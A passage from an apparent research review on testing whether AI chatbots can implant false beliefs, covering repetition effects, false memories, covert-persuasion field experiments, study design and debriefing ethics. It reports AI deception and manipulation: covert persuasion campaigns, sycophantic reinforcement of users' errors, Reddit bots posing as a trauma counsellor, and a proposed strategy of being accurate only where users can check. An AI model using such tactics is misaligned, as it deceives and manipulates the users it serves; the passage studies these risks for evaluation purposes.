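| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first exposure raised the rating by 0.62, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. Differences beyond nine exposures were not statistically significant. All the repetitions came in one sitting of about an hour, so the results show how the effect levels off without fading between exposures. Hassan and Barber expect repetitions spread over time to have a larger effect, but didn't test this.

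*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies and estimated the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people and found the effect both immediately and after a day, a week and a month.

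The effect also has limits. When people learned at first exposure that a statement was false, repetition made it seem slightly less true on average. Hassan and Barber also describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated, up to seven times, the claim that microcredit reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion lowered belief. Repetition might therefore increase belief more when a chatbot mentions a claim in passing while helping with something else than when it keeps returning to the same argument.

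### Repeated suggestion and false memories

Repeating misinformation to witnesses has a modest effect. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* reports two experiments that gave people false details either once or three times. Repetition increased errors by 0.47 standard deviations when the details came in written interviews and by 0.27 when they came in videos. All three repetitions happened within 10 to 20 minutes, which the paper calls a weak imitation of a criminal investigation. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes more intense cases, in which a child may face repeated suggestive questions from family, therapists and police who are all convinced that abuse took place.

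In the dispute over implanted childhood memories, Brewin and Andrews largely agree with their opponents, Nash and colleagues, that repetition is a danger. Brewin and Andrews worry most about a trusted person repeatedly making an event seem plausible while encouraging someone to recollect it. A chatbot that a person consults every evening about their childhood could do both.

However, the evidence for a dose effect is weaker than this agreement suggests. In the Irish study of the shopping-mall story, false memories became more common over two interviews, but every participant had both, so the rise may partly reflect extra weeks of thinking about the story. A study described in *Unringing the bell* used a better comparison, which separates the effect of strong suggestion from the effect of being interviewed three times. All participants had three interviews, but some interviewers only built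 rapport and said that the participants' parents had reported the false events, while others also used guided imagery, praise for details and pressure to try harder.

### Successive turns and successive conversations

Most of an AI system's persuasive effect within a conversation may come early. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people rated how far they accepted the persuasion after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose over the first turns but did not differ significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. When a second AI agent in the conversation announced that it was persuaded, people's acceptance rose immediately. Asking the same question five times in a few minutes may encourage people to report some change, so the pattern of change across turns is more informative than the total increase.

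Other experiments can't provide this curve because their participants decided how long to talk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, people could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average. Those who stayed longest were probably the most interested, so comparing long conversations with short ones would mix the effect of length with the effect of interest.

Follow-ups after a single conversation measure how much of its effect remains, but not what a second conversation would add. Chan and colleagues tested memory after one week, Costello and colleagues followed up on conspiracy beliefs after two months, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks.

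Jones and colleagues tested how a model's past accuracy affects its ability to persuade people who consult it repeatedly about questions with right answers. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people saw the correct answer after every conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

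Reliance on the model started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This counts against the idea that a chatbot needs weeks to earn enough trust to mislead someone. It also suggests that a model could give accurate advice wherever the user can check it and false answers only to questions the user will never be able to check, such as who was behind an assassination. Single-session tests would miss this strategy.

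### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct test of repeated persuasion is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

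The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The effect in each of the seven weekly surveys was between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend.

The chatbot made few attempts at persuasion during the eight weeks, though. On average, the basic income came up in only 3.0 conversations when the chatbot favoured it and 1.8 when the chatbot opposed it, and 40% of people never encountered it. The relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, with no sign of a larger effect. But even the first group had only about two persuasive conversations, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule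 out an effect that doubles with exposure. The experiment is good evidence that occasional brief mentions have little cumulative effect, but it provides little evidence about daily arguments.

Some results fit rapid fading. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people with recent openings may differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade. In a separate part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

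People with the covert persuader also showed signs of resistance. They were slightly more likely to say the platform was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't trust it less or send significantly fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to take part.

### Longer trials of attachment, loneliness and trust

Several other teams have studied repeated use, mostly to learn how it affects people's feelings and relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied loneliness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model tried to befriend its users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested models that remembered personal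 information. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared flattering, challenging and neutral models. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published *Talk2AI*, a collection of debates between Italians and four models.

| Study | People | Contact | Main outcomes | Beliefs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Loneliness, socialising, dependence | None |
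| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Liking, attachment, wellbeing | Whether AI is conscious |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | Closeness, perceived competence, use of advice | None |
| *Sycophantic AI* | 1,400 | 12 conversations in three weeks | Social satisfaction, preference for AI advice | None |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 770 | Four weekly conversations | Self-reported opinion change | Opinions on the assigned topic |

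The result on consciousness comes closest to belief implantation. After a month, people who had talked with the friendlier models believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief takes repeated exposure to form.

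Timing could also explain the difference. The single-conversation group gave its final answers a month after talking to the model, while the other group had just finished a month of daily conversations. One conversation may have had an effect that faded. The study also didn't randomly assign people to the groups, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Measures of attachment and loneliness are poor substitutes for measures of belief, so neither Kirk and colleagues' study nor Fang and colleagues' study can provide a value of *b* for a false claim. Over the month of Kirk and colleagues' study, people came to find the friendly models less engaging but became sadder about parting from them, so even feelings about the same chatbot changed in different directions. In Fang and colleagues' study, heavier users were lonelier, but people chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more.

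Carrillo and colleagues did ask about opinions, but had no control group that chatted about a neutral topic. They also asked people how much the conversation had changed their views, which is less reliable than comparing ratings from before and after.

### Memory, agreement and trust in real products

Many chatbots now store information about the user and bring it into later conversations. This could help a persuader resume an argument where it left off, but studies so far have mostly found that memory has no effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people felt closer to the model and judged it more competent with each session, whether or not it remembered them. Memory did not lead people to accept more impossible suggestions for using a household object. People did accept more plausible suggestions when the model had memory, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and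 may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly made no difference. Neither study tested a model that used its memory to promote the same falsehood over several days, which a safety test would need to cover.

A chatbot can also strengthen errors that the user brings to it. Fang and colleagues cite research in which chatbots tended to echo users' beliefs at the expense of accuracy. The philosopher Lucy Osler, in *Hallucinating with AI* (2026), argues that people who rely on chatbots to think, remember and tell stories about themselves can form false beliefs jointly with them. Sometimes the chatbot introduces the error, and sometimes it affirms and elaborates on a suspicion or distorted memory that the person supplies. The argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how often this happens, but an experiment with a fixed false claim would not capture the second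 process.

The simple model can be extended to include it. Suppose that, as well as adding *b* points, each session adds an amount proportional to what the person already believes, because the chatbot agrees more warmly with a more confident user. If *g* is that proportion, the effect after each session is:

*b* + (*r* + *g*) × the effect after the previous session

With *b* = 5, *r* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.3, belief grows as if 90% of the effect survived each gap, so ten sessions produce 33 points instead of the 12 they would produce with *g* = 0. If *r* + *g* reaches 1, belief keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. These values are invented, but they illustrate how a model that only agrees with its user could keep a belief growing when it would otherwise level off.

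Trust might increase *b* as well. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues began their covert campaign, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The campaign had a larger effect on people who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Designing a dose study

A study of accumulation should randomly assign both the number of persuasive sessions and the time between them. It should also keep total contact equal, because people who talk to a chatbot 12 times may come to trust it whatever it says. Researchers could give everyone 12 conversations of the same length over four weeks and vary only how many promote a false claim. The rest would be neutral, like the chats about autumn that Velez and colleagues used as a comparison. The claim could describe an invented event,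 such as the lighthouse keepers' strike of 1958.

The last column below shows what the simple model predicts just after the final session if each persuasive session adds 5 points and 80% of the effect carries over from one session to the next.

| Group | Sessions that promote the claim | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 0 points |
| One early | 1 | 0.4 points |
| One late | 12 | 5 points |
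| Four together | 9, 10, 11 and 12 | 14.8 points |
| Four spread out | 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 9.5 points |
| Every session | 1 to 12 | 23.3 points |

Four of the five persuaded groups hear the claim for the last time on the same day, which avoids the problem in Kirk and colleagues' comparison. Comparing the immediate effects in the "one early" and "one late" groups tests whether 11 friendly conversations make people easier to persuade. If four spread-out sessions work better than four together, spacing helps a falsehood stick, contrary to the simple model. If 12 sessions work less well than four, people are probably resisting. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 390 people per group, or 2,350 in total.

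Testers should measure belief before and after each session, and again a month after the last one. Suppose the net effect is 8 points after session 3, 6 points before session 4 and 10 points after it. Then 75% of the effect (6 ÷ 8) lasted until session 4, which added 4 points. Measuring both before and after each session lets testers distinguish fading, where the effect shrinks between sessions, from saturation, where each new session adds less.

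Asking people about the claim often may change the result. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was only 0.10 standard deviations when people judged a statement's truth on first seeing it, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, notes that explaining a belief can also change how a person rates it, so the order of the questions matters. A random half of each group should therefore answer questions about the claim only at the end of the four weeks and at the follow-up. If their answers differ from the other half's, the earlier questions had an effect. Mixing the claim with a dozen unrelated statements would make its importance less obvious.

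### Dropouts and stopping rules

People drop out of long studies. Carrillo and colleagues started with 2,644 registered users and kept only the 770 who completed all four conversations and passed their checks. If people who found the model annoying or unconvincing were more likely to leave, the results would make it look more persuasive than it was. Better-run studies lost far fewer participants. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, about 10% of those who began didn't finish, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between conditions.

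Testers should analyse everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who skipped sessions, and should pay for the final survey separately so that people who quit the conversations still have a reason to answer it. If some people never return, testers can calculate how much their absence could change the result. Suppose 20% of the persuaded group disappears and the net effect among the rest is 10 points. If the missing people's beliefs didn't change, the true effect is 8 points, and if they moved 10 points the other way, it is 6. People who leave early may still believe the false claim, so testers need to contact them with the truth, as Akbulut and colleagues did by debriefing participants who had completed only some sessions.

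A study that tries to build up a false belief also needs stopping rules written before it begins. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and they changed its instructions. In a dose study, testers could end the persuasion for anyone who becomes distressed, starts acting on the claim outside the study, or rates it above 90 in two consecutive sessions. They could also have someone outside the team decide to pause the whole study if more than a set number of people meet any of these conditions.

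Testers who stop a study early because the effect already looks convincing need a stricter standard of evidence. If they check for a significant difference at five points during the study and stop as soon as they find one, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Participants whose persuasive sessions end early for safety should stay in the analysis with the ratings they have already given, because leaving out the people whose beliefs changed most would make the model look safer than it is.

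## Whether laboratory results predict influence in daily life

Almost every experiment described so far paid people to talk to a model about a subject that researchers had chosen. Ecological validity is how far results obtained this way hold in the settings where people normally use the system. For a persuasive chatbot, it depends on whether people come across the model's message, pay attention to it, and believe it despite other sources and their existing views. The new belief then has to last until they have an occasion to act on it, and they have to act. A paid study guarantees that people see the message and pay attention to it, but it usually ends before researchers can observe whether the belief lasts or leads to action.

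In Velez and colleagues' field experiment on universal basic income, one open conversation shifted opinion about ten times as far as the eight-week covert campaign. Assigning people to the covert chatbot raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing its side by only 51 percentage points. If the assignment affected nobody else, the effect on people who had such a conversation was about 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average of 0.034. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five arose after exposure, because the chatbot's remarks were brief asides and were sometimes weeks old by the final survey.

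### Coming across the message

When a study exposes everyone in one group to an argument, it overstates the average effect on a population in which few people hear that argument. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes 250,000 US conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01%.

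Political use of AI assistants rose on Election Day, when about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on better-known contests. Most voters probably know little about a judicial race, so many of a biased assistant's chances to influence votes would come where people are easiest to persuade.

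A chatbot that raises a subject only when it fits the conversation may take a long time to do so. Velez and colleagues' chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the people assigned to it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to every version of the platform, which raised the share to 60%. They had also picked a fairly common subject, since economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

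A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade users, but they would be more likely to notice, as they did in May 2025 when xAI's Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. In Velez and colleagues' final survey, people rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The openly persuasive chatbot scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one, and the covert chatbot scored 0.13 higher.

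A single-session study can also underestimate a message's influence in daily life, because it misses any effect that builds up when a person encounters the same message repeatedly.

### Paying attention

Participants read the model's arguments because they are paid to, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's texts, so laboratory effects are too large. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some US campaigns used language models to text voters before the midterms. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites these figures to argue that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion".

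For every 100,000 voters texted, 1,700 replied and between 170 and 340 had long conversations. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study would have changed about 21 votes in every 100 on a hypothetical ballot proposal. If everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the people in that study, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would gain about 360 votes, or less than half a percent of the people it texted. The few who stayed for an hour may have given the chatbot more attention than most paid participants do, although an hour of texting can include long gaps.

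*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes a similar argument from cost. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult. The essay cites an estimate that a language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is real but modest, given that a model can write an argument for almost nothing.

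People who join paid studies may also be unusually persuadable. When Velez and colleagues tried out their two models on members of an online research panel, a single conversation shifted opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters in the main experiment. This is only weak evidence because the two surveys weren't designed for comparison.

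### Hearing from other sources

In a typical study, participants hear only from the model while they talk to it. Google DeepMind even forbade participants in its policy experiments to leave the browser window. In daily life people also hear from friends, doctors, newspapers and other chatbots, and these sources will often contradict a falsehood. Costello and colleagues found that corrections could reverse the rise in belief after a model had promoted a conspiracy theory. For this reason also, effects in the laboratory are usually larger than those in daily life. They could be smaller if a person's friends repeat the same falsehood, or if the person checks a chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot.

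Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, whose study McVerry describes, found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more. They also tested whether an easy way to check its answers would help. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers gave some people no way to check the answer, showed others a small warning icon, let others click a button to verify the answer, and required others to click it before going on.

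Nearly half of the people who could verify the assistant's claims did so, and they were less likely to accept the false ones. The icon alone wasn't enough to reduce acceptance, and trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked.

Clicking may not fully explain why those who clicked were more sceptical, because people who already doubted the answer had more reason to click. A sounder comparison is between everyone who had a button to verify the answer and everyone who didn't, and those with the button were again more sceptical. But a checking rate of nearly half is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use, where checking takes more than one click and there is no button as a prompt. On the other hand, someone who really has cancer would have more reason to check than a participant given a question from a list.

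### Caring about the topic

Experiments often use topics that participants have barely thought about, which makes their views easier to change. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions on it. A presidential election is a much harder test of persuasion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion during several real campaigns.

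More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and on the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

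In the US, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. These shifts are larger than those typical of video advertisements but smaller than the 15-point average among people who initially disagreed in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of policy issues, though that study used different models and questions. Loyalty to a well-known candidate seems to weaken persuasion without preventing it. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

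Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes that the model also made some inaccurate claims despite its instructions. Some participants may therefore have picked up false beliefs along with a new opinion of a candidate, but a preference score doesn't measure those beliefs.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real politics. This could bias the results either way. The warning may put participants on their guard, but by taking part they also agree to hear the argument out, which many voters would not do. The outcomes were stated preferences and voting intentions rather than votes.

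Caring about a topic doesn't always protect people from being misled. A patient who dreads chemotherapy may want the claim about ginger to be true, so a study of indifferent participants could understate the danger for personal decisions like this.

### Keeping the belief and acting on it

Most studies measure belief within minutes of the persuasion attempt, so they overstate how much of the change will remain when the person votes or buys something. It is less clear whether they overstate or understate the effect on actions, because beliefs and actions don't always change together.

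*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* counted people as signing a petition only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of its two experiments, talking to a persuasive model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with talking to a model about a neutral topic. Of eight strategies, instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A test that measured only opinion change would therefore have missed much of the effect on behaviour.

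The paper also reports almost no correlation (0.05) between a model's effect on support and its effect on signing, across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the contrast between strategies is better evidence than this correlation.

Advice can change people's behaviour without much changing their understanding. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended cutting back on spending. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty and grasp of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

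Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet donated no differently from people who had received no advice. If some advisers recommended giving and others recommended keeping the money, their effects may have cancelled out. Even so, a developer can't infer how much a model influences people's actions from how convincing they find it.

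### The missing evidence of mass persuasion

Tadepalli argues more broadly that models able to outdo champion debaters should have had visible effects by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. A late swing caused by the advertisements should have favoured Republicans, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Abroad, OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

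The influence operations and the unanswered texts are good evidence that reaching people is hard. The election results are weaker evidence, because an AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message, while the experiments that Tadepalli contrasts with the midterms mostly tested conversations. Many things also affect an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect of AI.

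Covert influence is also hard to observe. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the ones it misses may be better run. But this argument could explain away any absence of evidence. Velez and colleagues knew exactly who had the covert chatbot, and the upper end of their confidence interval was still only 0.069 standard deviations.

One experiment did find a strong effect. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o answer people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that its accounts changed minds at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments, but the two tests measured success differently. The Reddit accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study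 more realistic because harmful persuaders will lie too. That seems right about the messages, but the audience was unusual, since people on ChangeMyView ask others to challenge their opinions. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion broadly defined.

Some propagandists may achieve their aims even if no one believes them. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes Clemson University research on a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The researchers tracked the campaign's fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. Such operations usually aim to change what people talk about. A test of belief would miss this effect, but it is also a different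 harm from belief implantation.

Tadepalli and Simon mostly address what AI persuasion is achieving in the world, whereas a capability test measures what it could achieve. Someone might solve the problem of getting people's attention by owning the platform or by targeting one person. The model that tried to talk an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code had to persuade only one person, whose role included considering other people's code. A paid participant who reads every message is a fair stand-in for a target like that, but a poor one for the audience of mass propaganda. Developers should publish the effect of a conversation separately from any estimate of how many people would have one. Otherwise, a model could get a reassuring score only because nobody has yet found an audience for it.

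Trusted assistants get attention more easily than campaigns do because people come to them with questions. Campaigns have noticed this advantage. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, as saying that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system to influence what chatbots say about candidates, so the claim may be exaggerated.

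Velez and colleagues' result suggests that a company can't easily influence users by having its assistant drop hints. But their chatbot had instructions to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The experiment provides little evidence about an assistant that gives a false answer to a user's question, as the one in Liao and Sundar's study did.

### More realistic tests

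Testers could let people use an assistant for their own purposes and wait for them to raise a subject on a prepared list, but many never will. Velez and colleagues assigned people to the covert chatbot in advance, so their comparison included many who never saw its message. When assignment raises exposure by only 51 percentage points, detecting a given effect on the people exposed takes nearly four times as many participants as it would if assignment fully determined exposure (1 ÷ 0.51² ≈ 3.8).

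Testers could avoid most of this loss by waiting until the subject comes up and then having the software choose at random between a false answer and an accurate one, so that everyone in the comparison has raised the subject themselves. Testers still couldn't control the mix of subjects, so they could compare two models fairly only if users happened to ask both about similar things.

A study could also let a random half of participants look things up during and after the conversation. The difference between the halves would measure how much being able to search protects people on average, whether or not they do it. This works badly with invented events, because a search for the lighthouse keepers' strike would find nothing, which might reveal that it was made up. With real topics, people would find different pages on different days. Testers could supply a fixed collection of pages instead,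 but they would then decide what a sceptical participant can discover.

To measure lasting belief, testers could send a survey some weeks later that appears to come from an unrelated study, so that participants have less reason to give the answer they think the first researchers wanted. In the meantime, some would drop out and others would hear about the topic elsewhere, so the test would need more people. Testers should also commit to the follow-up whatever the first result is. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, and therefore couldn't measure how long the effect lasted.

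Real behaviour is the most convincing outcome to measure but the least sensitive, because people act less often than they change a rating, and for more reasons. If 5% of the comparison group acts and the model raises this to 7%, a test needs about 2,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers can also study only harmless actions, such as signing a petition or giving up £1, because they can't let a false claim lead anyone to do something like refuse a vaccine.

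## The ethics of deceiving participants

If testers warn participants that a chatbot will try to make them believe in a strike that never happened, the study measures how well people resist deception they expect. To measure how well the model deceives people who haven't been warned, testers have to hide the study's purpose and let the model tell participants something false. If the model succeeds, the testers then have to correct false beliefs that the study was designed to produce.

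### What the rules require

Most research-ethics rules in the US derive from the Belmont Report. A government commission published it in 1979, after the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Under its principles, researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, avoid harming them, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers may withhold information from participants only if the study can't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate.

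The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

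Two of these conditions are hard to meet in a test of belief implantation. The main risk to participants is that they leave believing a falsehood, but testers can disclose only the general kind of risk in advance, because naming the falsehood would ruin the test. Early debriefing also conflicts with measuring retention, because testing how much of a false belief survives for a month requires leaving people deceived for a month. That seems acceptable for a false belief about a car in a robbery video, but not for one about a medicine the participant takes.

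In the US, neither document generally binds a company that tests its own product with its own money, so a lot depends on what review the company sets up for itself.

### How well debriefing works

Both documents rely on debriefing to put things right, and several research teams have checked whether it does.

*Unringing the bell* followed the 123 Irish participants who had heard the false story about getting lost in a shopping centre. At the end of the second interview, the interviewer told each participant that the researchers, not the participant's relative, had made the story up, and explained why. The interviewer also explained the difference between remembering an event and believing it happened, and asked about each. Three days later, a different researcher sent a follow-up survey, so that participants would feel less pressure to please the interviewer.

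| | Before debriefing | Straight after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered getting lost | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Believed it had happened | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Either | 66% | 14% | 12% |

(Before the debriefing, the interviewers asked about belief only if the participant reported no memory, so the first two figures in that column add up. The later ones overlap.)

Belief in the event fell sharply within minutes, but memories of it took days to fade. Like Piaget with his kidnapper, most people who still remembered the event no longer believed in it. Only two participants both remembered and believed it at the follow-up, and both seemed to be thinking of another time when they might really have got lost. Richer memories were more likely to persist, which is worrying if a model is good at eliciting detail. One participant still had a feeling that the event was real and attributed it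 to the amount of time spent talking about it.

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried the harder task of weakening false memories before telling participants the truth. According to the University of Portsmouth (2021), the experiment had 52 participants, and the false events included running away and being in a car accident. After three interviews, 27% of the group given gentle suggestion and 56% of the group given strong suggestion had false memories. The researchers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and asked where each of their memories came from. A new interviewer later explained that repeated requests to recall something can create false memories.

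The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, and memories of true events were affected less. Those figures match the rates at the first interview, when the suggestion had already begun, so the techniques reversed the later increase but not the initial effect. A year later, after a full debriefing, 5% still had a false memory. But *Unringing the bell* reports that about a quarter of participants at the same follow-up still either remembered the event or accepted that it had happened.

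The reminders may not work everywhere. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) falsely told 294 people that they had earlier reported a childhood event they had actually denied. Some then received training about the sources of memories before hearing the suggestion again. Afterwards, about 25% of both the trained and untrained groups reported a false belief or memory. A tester can tell participants the truth in a debriefing, so this failure matters less for them than for ordinary users, who may never find out that a chatbot misled them.

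False news is closer to what a model might spread. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted people a week after showing them invented stories about Covid-19 and then explaining which ones were false. False memories of the stories had fallen from 12% to about 7%, and small effects on health plans, such as whether to download a contact-tracing app, had disappeared. Only about a third of the original participants are in the follow-up analysis, and those who came back may have paid more attention to the debriefing. They had also become less likely to accept fake stories they hadn't seen before, perhaps because they had learned something useful or perhaps just because they expected another trick.

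Every group in that study was debriefed, because the researchers were unwilling to let people leave misinformed during a pandemic. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, debriefed everyone but still had a comparison group, because they varied whether people answered the questions before or after the debriefing. Vaccine misinformation raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. Among people who answered after a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The difference between those figures was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have achieved little, and it clearly didn't remove the whole effect. Standard debriefings did work for harmless myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

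Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger version. Participants read a detailed correction right after the researchers measured their beliefs, and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. This made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. But the text beside the button stated the right answer, so people may have repeated it without being convinced. Clayton and colleagues call for studies of whether the change is sincere and lasts.

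### A second conversation to undo the first

Costello and colleagues combined a written debriefing with a correction from a model. People who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory first read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o. It had the whole earlier transcript, including the first model's instructions, and had to identify and rebut each false claim.

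In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, which used the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below its starting level. Almost all the theories were false, so the average participant left better informed, which is more than the Belmont Report requires.

However, participants gave the final rating right after the correction, when they had just learned that the first model had deceived them. Nobody knows what they believed a month later. Some participants' belief may also never have come back down, which the averages would not show. In an exploratory analysis, the first conversation had raised belief in other conspiracy theories that it had not covered. The correction addressed only claims from the transcript, and the researchers did not remeasure general belief in conspiracies afterwards. A correction that rebuts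 false claims could also miss true claims used to mislead.

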